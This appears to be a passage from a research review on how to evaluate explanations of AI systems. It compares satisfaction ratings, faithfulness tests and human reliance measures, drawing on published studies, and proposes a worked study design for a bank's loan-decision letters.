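Without explanations, people in Schemmer and colleagues' study switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They usually kept their own answers and showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad, though Schemmer and colleagues take the high relative self-reliance (RSR) as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the gap between the two switching rates was about 8 percentage points.

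The rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not (p = 0.54). These results leave open the possibility that the explanations simply made people follow more advice. The researchers rule this out because RSR would then have fallen significantly too, but going by the reported test statistic, the data are compatible with a fall in RSR of about 10 points, as large as the rise in RAIR.

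Trust ratings were practically the same in both groups, so they didn't reflect any of this. Within the groups, people with higher trust scores switched to correct advice slightly more often, but also gave up correct answers slightly more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link of this kind, with a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust scale and following the AI's recommendations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to have lower trust scores. A trust score can therefore roughly indicate how much advice someone will follow, but not whether they will follow the right advice.

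Sometimes an explanation raises one ratio but lowers the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples gave a RAIR between 0.3 and 32.9 points higher than highlighted features did, but an RSR between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower than no explanation did.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the two-step design. People who have already worked through a case may be more likely to question the advice, or may stick to their first answer. An officer who sees the model's recommendation as soon as they open the file might follow it much more often.

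### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose the model is right on 95% of applications like the one the officer is reviewing, and the officer is right on 60%. Following the model is sensible, but the usual method would count it as over-reliance in the one case in 20 where the model is wrong.

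They compare people with an ideal decision-maker instead, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. Their measures need four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score, choosing between the two answers case by case.
- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person does.
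- B is the real person's score.

Then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

In the loan example, suppose a careful reader could spot every mistake from the files. R₀ is 70%, and R is 90% because only the 10 applications that both got wrong would still be decided wrongly. The ideal decision-maker would follow the model in 40 of the 60 disagreements, or 67%.

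| | Letters | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the officer followed the model | 42/60 = 70% | 26/60 = 43% |
| Best possible accuracy at that rate (Rᵐ) | 88% | 76% |
| Actual accuracy (B) | 68% | 68% |
| Reliance loss | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The officer with letters follows the model about as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but in the wrong cases. Encouraging this officer to trust the model either more or less would achieve very little. The officer with highlights is better at judging advice and would gain most from following the model more often.

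In real data, nobody knows how many mistakes a perfect reader could spot. Guo and colleagues calculate a high estimate of R by treating every outcome as knowable, and a low estimate by grouping similar cases together. Using the high estimate means blaming people for some mistakes that no one could have foreseen.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI of similar ability. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people follow the AI too much. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answer on, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

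Guo and colleagues also point out that the ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it only restates part of the case and the advice. Real people miss things, so explanations can help them. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to show where the AI tends to be right instead of only describing how it decides. This might well improve decisions, but it is a different aim from faithfulness.

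### Trusted explanations and better decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found in two experiments that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered and was right 75% of the time.

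For half of the plates, the AI's explanation listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised, to which people could apply general rules such as "nuts are high in fat". For the other half, the explanation showed four photographs of supposedly similar plates. In a separate task, other participants saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar plates |
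|---|---|---|
| Decision task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Prediction task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Prediction task: accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the decision task, the 65 people who saw explanations trusted the AI significantly more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates, and 63% preferred the lists. But they accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers with the lists, compared with 37% with the similar plates, which was also a significant difference (p = 0.01). A developer who went by the trust ratings would have chosen the explanation that led people to accept more wrong answers.

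The developer would not have seen the problem from overall accuracy, which works out at roughly 73% with the lists and 74% with the photographs because the AI was usually right. Explanations of either kind did seem to help. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for 19 people who saw only the AI's answers and 46% for 18 who had no AI.

In the prediction task, which had 183 participants, the preference reversed. Most people trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% said they would rather use that version to assess food. Their predictions were equally accurate with both versions. So neither the ratings nor the prediction scores would have shown which explanation helped people catch the AI's errors.

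Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict its answers, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photographs. When they only had to decide about the food, they could accept the AI's answer without that effort, and they may even have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of the AI's competence. Eleven more people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs. This fits the theory, since thinking aloud also forces people to pay attention, but the group was very small. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

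The experiments compared only two styles of explanation on one subject, so they don't show that people usually trust the worse explanation more. They also couldn't test faithfulness, because the researchers made up the AI's answers and explanations instead of taking them from a model. In one case, the AI had supposedly mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four photographs revealed the mistake. A real system might show four photographs of churros, the correct food, and still get the fat content wrong.

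Simulated AIs are still common in this research. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, seven used them, and 20 tested laypeople instead of the people who would use such a system at work.

### Explanations of real image classifiers

Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies for *HIVE* (2021), with 950 people, on explanations of real image classifiers. They tested GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heat maps of the important parts of a photograph, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the photograph to patches of photographs from the training data. In one task, people saw a classifier's prediction of a bird's species with an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations.

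| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. This may be true, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much of that trust the explanations caused. The small gaps between the two columns are better evidence, because they show that the explanations did little to help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

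In a harder task, people saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. With GradCAM heat maps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heat maps were therefore no help when the classifier was wrong, which is when people most needed help.

Participants still valued the explanations. They would switch to a classifier that gave no explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving.

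### Explanations written by language models

Language models write much more readable explanations than those in these older studies, but the newer experiments have found similar problems. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its written explanations.

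| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the accuracy of participants' decisions by about 3 percentage points, to 65%. Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the accuracy of the final decision, so they report that explanations improved appropriate reliance. But they also point out that participants hadn't become measurably better at telling good advice from bad. Participants followed more of the advice, and most of it was good. Following all of it would have given them 75% accuracy.

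The experiment also tested a form of transparency by showing some people what GPT-5.1 concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict. This raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared mainly when the two partial verdicts agreed. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. If the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made people's decisions worse.

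If explanations mostly make people follow more advice, more persuasive explanations might make them follow even more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, where 320 people predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions, either alone or with explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't change significantly (p = 0.44). Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive styles may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

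Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy was 37.0% when they answered questions alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they then saw its explanation. But they felt significantly more confident after reading the explanation. A questionnaire at that point would probably have made the explanation look helpful.

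Explanations can still improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis list some designs that did, including ones that make people think before they accept the advice. But ordinary highlights and examples had no clear effect overall.

### A false explanation that improves decisions

Unlike ratings, reliance measures test whether an explanation helps people decide, but they can't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that explains its decisions about texts by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People could learn from the highlights when to rely on the system, even though the highlights don't show how it reached its decisions.

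Users will find content words more convincing than commas, so they will follow the system when it is right and highlights content words, and ignore it when it is wrong and highlights commas. Someone who did this consistently would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 1, the best possible scores. But every explanation is false, because the highlighted words and commas did not affect the decision.

A system that could always detect its own errors could correct them, so nobody will build exactly this one. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how convincing an explanation is and whether the model is right will help users to some degree. Such a correlation could easily arise by accident. A language model might write smoother reasons for easy questions, which it also tends to get right. Users would benefit from noticing the smoothness, even if the reasons were invented. A plain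 estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct would give them the same help without being presented as a description of the model's reasoning.

A faithful explanation can also lower the scores. Suppose an applicant from the south side has a good record but later defaults. The officer first decides to approve the loan, but the bank's postcode model advises refusal. If the letter truthfully gives the postcode as the reason, the officer may reject the advice, and RAIR falls. If the letter falsely cites unstable employment, the officer may switch, and RAIR rises. RAIR depends only on whether the loan was repaid, so the officer scores worse for refusing to judge people by where they live.

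The two-model argument also applies to reliance. If the postcode model and the record model give the same advice with the same letters, an officer will make the same decisions with either. The applicants will repay or default regardless of which model the bank uses, so the reliance scores will be identical. Adding applicant E, for whom the two models give different advice, helps less here than in a prediction test, because a reliance test scores the officer on whether E repaid, not on whether the officer understood why the model refused.

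Some measures don't separate whether a prediction is correct from whether its explanation is faithful. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for medical AI based on how often users trust the explanations of correct predictions and distrust the explanations of wrong ones. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a model can make a wrong prediction and explain it faithfully. A doctor who correctly trusted such an explanation as a faithful account of the mistake would get a lower score. Blind trust can also score highly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate that someone who trusted all 809 predictions of a model that got 757 right would score 0.97 out of 1.

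### When is usefulness enough?

Sometimes people only need help with the decision in front of them. Someone counting birds from photographs wants to identify the species correctly, and it may not matter much whether a heat map shows what the classifier used, as long as it helps people catch the classifier's mistakes. A good reliance test is then the most relevant evidence, because it measures whether the explanation helps them decide. The test needs realistic cases, the people who will use the system, and enough wrong advice to show how they respond to it. It also needs a comparison with advice given without an explanation, since the advice may provide all the benefit.

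The test depends on knowing the right answers, which is hard in lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Using only past loans avoids this problem but leaves out the refused applicants, for whom the explanations may matter most.

The results may also stop applying when the model or the cases change. If convincing explanations happen to accompany correct advice in one town, the bank can't assume that they will in another. A faithful explanation helps somewhat here, because an officer who knows that the model uses postcodes can expect worse advice in a town where postcodes are a poor guide to repayment.

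An explanation can help the officer make excellent decisions and still mislead people who act on the reasons it gives. An applicant who reads in the letter that low income was the problem may spend a year trying to earn more, and the model will refuse them again because of their postcode. An engineer who believes the letter will look for the fault in the wrong part of the model, and an auditor who believes it will miss the discrimination.

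## Are satisfaction and trust ratings still worth collecting?

There is a decent case for keeping satisfaction and trust questionnaires, even though faithfulness, prediction and reliance tests each pick up something that ratings miss. A questionnaire takes only a few minutes to fill in, and the best-known satisfaction scale was never meant to be used alone.

### From satisfaction to performance

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that a good and satisfying explanation helps users form a good mental model (their own understanding of the system). The mental model then allows them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Hoffman and colleagues recommended measuring each step in this chain, and warned researchers not to assume that people who perform well also have good mental models. *Measures for explainable AI*, the journal version, calls the chain deficient as a psychological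 model and uses it mainly as a guide to what needs measuring.

A study that measures only satisfaction therefore omits the links that Hoffman's team wanted to test. Even if every link holds, satisfaction may predict performance only weakly. Suppose satisfaction correlates at 0.5 with the quality of the mental model, which correlates at 0.5 with performance. If the links are linear and satisfaction affects performance only through the mental model, satisfaction and performance correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Satisfaction would account for about 6% of the variation in performance.

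How well people understand a system may not be linked to how well they predict or operate it. *Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which better diagrams of a system didn't go with better predictions of it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding.

The chain also has no step that tests whether the explanation is true of the model. To score a mental model, Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting how much of the user's account also appears in an expert's explanation, or in one that the AI generated. But if the bank scored officers against its own false income letter, an officer who repeated the letter would get full marks.

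### What ratings can add

An explanation can't help people who won't use it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest the most direct test of a system may be how easily prospective users adopt it. They note that explanations were added to early medical diagnosis systems because doctors wouldn't accept a computer's diagnosis on faith. They also admit that shallow explanations may persuade many users, so adoption shows only that people accept an explanation.

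Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a formula for explanations that recommend an action, such as how to get a loan next time:

value = average over people of (follows the advice × benefit from following it),

where the first term is 1 for people who follow the advice and 0 for everyone else. Suppose one truthful letter recommends a step that would always secure the loan, but only 10% of applicants take it. Another truthful letter recommends an easier step that half of applicants take, and it works for 60% of them. The easier step gets loans for 30% of applicants and the harder one for 10%, so the bank has good reason to ask which advice people would follow. The income letter might persuade 80% of applicants, but if the bank uses the postcode model, nobody benefits and the letter is worth nothing.

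Low ratings can also be a sign that a faithful explanation is too hard to follow, or that an explanation contains an obvious mistake. The ratings don't show what the problem is, but respondents will often describe it if there is a comment box next to the scale.

Ratings of perceived understanding are also worth comparing with a test of actual understanding. Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring both in *Explainability in Focus*, their report of a 2025 seminar at the Dagstuhl computer science centre in Germany. An overconfident person may use a system too much, and an underconfident one too little. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, test scores alone would have shown that the crowd workers understood little, but not that they thought they understood more.

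Ratings can be misleading on their own. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment on matching papers to peer reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but this group made significantly worse decisions than people who didn't see them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say that ratings measure only users' opinions, but still see a role for them alongside measures of behaviour.

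### Ranking explanations by computed measures

Machine learning researchers mostly evaluate explanations without users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the 25 they checked.

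One argument for computed measures is that they can cover many more explanations than a user study. In another paper titled *Position*, Dodge and Burnett (2020) point out that two-hour sessions in one of their studies covered only 14 decisions by an AI system, whereas software can generate thousands of explanations for inspection. They did this for a system that predicted reoffending and justified its predictions by citing similar people. One explanation predicted that a person would reoffend, then reported that only 2 of 8 similar people had done so. Such self-contradictory explanations were rare, so participants in an ordinary study might never see one.

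Dodge and Burnett then consider a deliberately bad solution. The system would say only that it had found 20 similar people who reoffended, rather than that 20 of 80 similar people did. The explanation would no longer refute itself, and readers would probably like it better, but it would hide the 60 people who didn't reoffend. Anyone who inspects the method can see the omission, but user ratings might well favour the change.

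Computed measures are a poor guide to what people think of explanations, as the weak correlations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* show. A good faithfulness score also doesn't make an explanation useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to help anyone. They want researchers to test whether explanations help with specific tasks.

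Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat this satisfaction rating with caution, partly because Kaur and colleagues found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

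### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, would make neither satisfaction nor faithfulness the goal. They value an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision, and say that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. They define three quantities:

- Theoretical value = the best possible score using the case file − the best possible score without it.
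- Complementary value = the best possible score using the case file − the best possible score from knowing only what people decided without the explanation.
- Behavioural value = people's actual score with the explanation − their score without it.

Suppose 60% of the applicants in a test repaid their loans, so always approving is right 60% of the time. Someone who made perfect use of the files would be right 90% of the time. Officers who see the model's advice without a letter are right 75% of the time, and nobody could do better by knowing only their decisions. Using the files can therefore add up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, and a letter could help officers gain the 15 they are missing. If letters raise their accuracy to 79%, they achieve about a quarter of the possible gain. If officers had started at 89%, even an ideal letter could add only one point, so we would learn little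 about the letter from a study that found no effect.

This calculation is worth doing before any user study. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Overall, explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions, but some of the studies may have used tasks where explanations had little chance of helping.

Better decisions are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. In an experiment that was later reanalyzed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that supposedly mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). People can't have learned how the AI worked from random words, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as following more of its advice.

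Faithfulness matters more when the decision is about the model itself. In another test by Guo and colleagues, a language model standing in for a person had to judge whether a second model had learned from toxic comments. Descriptions of the second model's five most important internal features raised accuracy by 4 points. An auditor might have to decide whether the bank uses the postcode model or the record model. If both are equally likely, guessing is right half the time. A letter that is the same under both models wouldn't improve on guessing, but letters that truthfully name each model's reasons would let the auditor be right every time.

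Even here, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose the letters always cited income under the postcode model and savings under the record model. Both reasons would be false, and a real auditor who believed them would be misled. But an ideal auditor who knew this pattern could identify the model every time, so the letters would have full value under the theory.

A stated decision can also leave out things that people care about. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader argued that a radiologist who must answer for mistakes may sensibly refuse to use an accurate black box. Another wanted to know whether people feel respected by the AI, and imagined a loan officer who approves a loan after learning that the model rejected the applicant because being trans made their job less secure. Hullman agreed that a fuller account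 should cover cases where researchers specify the decision wrongly. Ratings of fairness or respect could measure part of what is missing, but a letter that gives false reasons can also make people feel respected.

### Criticisms from the Dagstuhl seminar

The Dagstuhl participants criticised both technical evaluation and questionnaires. In a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Stumpf said that many studies never involve people and that researchers define and measure technical properties inconsistently. Another speaker had counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, and a third said few researchers repeat each other's studies. The group also found that its initial list of criteria was heavily technical and omitted or poorly defined several important ones, including trust, reliance and explanation satisfaction.

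Stumpf and colleagues warn that Hoffman's trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust. This is fair, since two of the questionnaire's items are about whether the tool works quickly and whether the user likes making decisions with it. They also say researchers have given too little attention to scales for perceived understanding. They would check an explanation's faithfulness before running any user study.

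Their advice on audits is less convincing. They list the auditor's self-reported trust in the system among the most important measures, but an auditor who discovers that the bank decides by postcode should trust the system less.

One useful case study is about intensive care. A nurse chooses which patient gets the only free bed, sees an AI's ranking with or without an explanation, and chooses again. The nurse then takes an optional prediction test and fills in the ratings. This order works well, but the study compares two real explanations with no explanation, so it can't show whether an invented explanation would have done just as well.

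### One study of the bank's letters

The bank could adapt this design to test its letters. Suppose it uses the postcode model and an explanation method that names the postcode as the reason.

The bank first tests faithfulness without human raters. It changes the factors that each letter names, runs the model again, and checks whether the decision changes as the letter implies. It also runs the explanation method on a copy of the model with a planted feature. If the letters fail these tests, the bank should fix them before recruiting raters.

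It then assigns loan officers at random to four groups, which all see the model's advice:

- No letter.
- A placebic letter, which says that the application did or didn't meet the model's criteria.
- A swapped letter, written for the record model, which cites income and missed payments.
- The real letter, which cites the postcode.

Shymanski and colleagues regard false explanations as distinct from placebic ones and generally unsuitable as a baseline, but say that comparing the two would be valuable. The bank needs both controls because the placebic letter shows how much officers respond to receiving any letter, while the swapped letter shows how much they respond to specific, believable reasons that are false.

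The swapped letter should be one written for another model rather than for another applicant. Another applicant's letter might mention three missed payments when the file shows none, and officers would rate it lower for the visible error. The bank also has to check that the swapped letters fail the faithfulness tests, because a letter written for one model can happen to be true of another.

#### Decisions, predictions and ratings

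Each officer reviews 20 old applications from people who have since repaid or defaulted on their loans. The officer decides alone, then sees the advice and any letter, and decides again. The bank uses only applications on which the two models agree, because otherwise the swapped letter would contradict the advice.

The intensive care design assumes an AI that is right 80% of the time, because a lower rate might turn people against it. At that rate, only four of the 20 recommendations are wrong. If officers would get 60% of those four cases right on their own, each officer has 2.4 chances on average to resist wrong advice. The bank therefore has to pool the results across officers, and can't conclude much about any one officer.

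Next, officers predict the model's decision on 12 new applications without letters or advice. Six are like applicant E, who has a good record but lives on the south side, so the two models give different decisions. Officers who have learned the postcode rule should get all 12 right, while those who believe the swapped letter should get only the other six. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends collecting a confidence rating and a short reason with each prediction. In an earlier prediction test that Dodge and Burnett describe, nearly everybody got certain questions right and certain others wrong, with or without explanations. A small pilot would help the bank find and replace such questions.

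Officers give their ratings last, before they learn their scores. They fill in the satisfaction scale, rate trust and distrust separately, and say how well they think they can predict the model. The group without letters skips the satisfaction scale. Asking for ratings earlier would draw attention to the letters and might change how officers use them. But one rating at the end can't show how trust changed after the model made a mistake, which Hoffman and colleagues wanted to track. Asking a single trust question after every fifth application would be a reasonable compromise.

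#### What the results would mean

| Result | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| Officers rate real and swapped letters equally, but predict better with real ones | The real letters inform officers, and ratings can't detect the false ones |
| Officers rate swapped letters higher and predict worse with them | Choosing by ratings would favour false letters |
| Officers rate placebic letters as highly as real ones | Ratings mostly reflect receiving a letter |
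| Officers rate real letters low but predict well with them | Officers understand the letters but dislike the wording or the model |
| Officers rate real letters low and predict badly with them | Officers can't follow the letters, though they are faithful |
| Real letters improve predictions but not decisions | Officers know how the model works but not when it is wrong, or they had little room to improve |
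| Real and swapped letters improve decisions equally | The benefit doesn't depend on the reasons being true |
| Officers follow more advice, whether right or wrong | The letters persuade without helping officers judge the advice |
| Officers rate real letters higher and predict better with them | Ratings agree with faithfulness for this model |

Some of these patterns have already appeared in other experiments. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, participants rated placebic and informative explanations similarly. The random highlights on hotel reviews improved decisions almost as much as the real ones did.

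Before calling two results equal, the bank would need to set the largest difference it would ignore, then run an equivalence test like the one Shymanski and colleagues used for ratings of pension advice.

If officers prefer the swapped letters, their comments may show whether they found the real letter unclear or objected to judging people by postcode. The bank can reword an unclear letter, but if officers object to the rule, it should change the model.

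Ratings might seem a much better guide to faithfulness if the bank used the record model, because the letter officers probably prefer would then be the true one. The bank would have to run the study with both models to learn about ratings in general.

### The cost, and what a small team could drop

With 70 officers in each group, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. If there were no difference, it would have about an 80% chance of ruling out one that large. Four groups need 280 officers. Each session would take 50 minutes, allowing 8 minutes for instructions, 90 seconds for each of the 20 applications, 30 seconds for each prediction and 6 minutes for ratings. All the sessions together would take about 233 hours, and testing both models would double this.

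This is large for the field, but not extreme. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) lists 21 comparative studies with 20 to 1,994 participants and a median of 160. Only two of them varied how faithful the explanations were.

Recruiting 280 loan officers may be harder than finding the hours for the study. Chen and Talwalkar worked with fraud analysts who had to take time from their normal jobs, and they describe many logistical problems. They recommend narrowing down the explanation methods with easier tests before involving real users. One option is to train a model to find the right answer from what a participant would see, including the explanation. If an explanation doesn't improve the model's answers, people are less likely to benefit from it.

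Language models can also stand in for participants at this stage. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. In a study where healthcare workers had used explanations to improve a model, 12 of the 14 models' rankings tended to agree with the human ranking, but only five did so reliably. A language model will order two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between people's average results. It can therefore help discard a clearly worse format, but it is unreliable for comparing real and swapped letters that people rate almost the same.

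A small team that mainly wants to know whether readers understand the model could drop the decision stage and keep only the real and swapped letters. Officers would read 12 applications with letters, make the 12 predictions and give their ratings. This would take 140 people about 26 minutes each, or 61 hours in total, roughly a quarter of the full study. The team would not learn whether the letters improve decisions or are better than no letter.

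Dropping the ratings would save only six minutes per person, so there is little reason to do it. The faithfulness tests should stay too, since they need no participants.

A team that can't recruit 140 people could still test faithfulness and then interview a few officers. *Measures for explainable AI* describes 10 to 12 participants as enough for studying mental models. Each officer would read some letters and explain in their own words how the model decides. If a quarter of officers misunderstood the letters in the same way, 12 interviews would have a 1 − 0.75¹², or about 97%, chance of including at least one of them.
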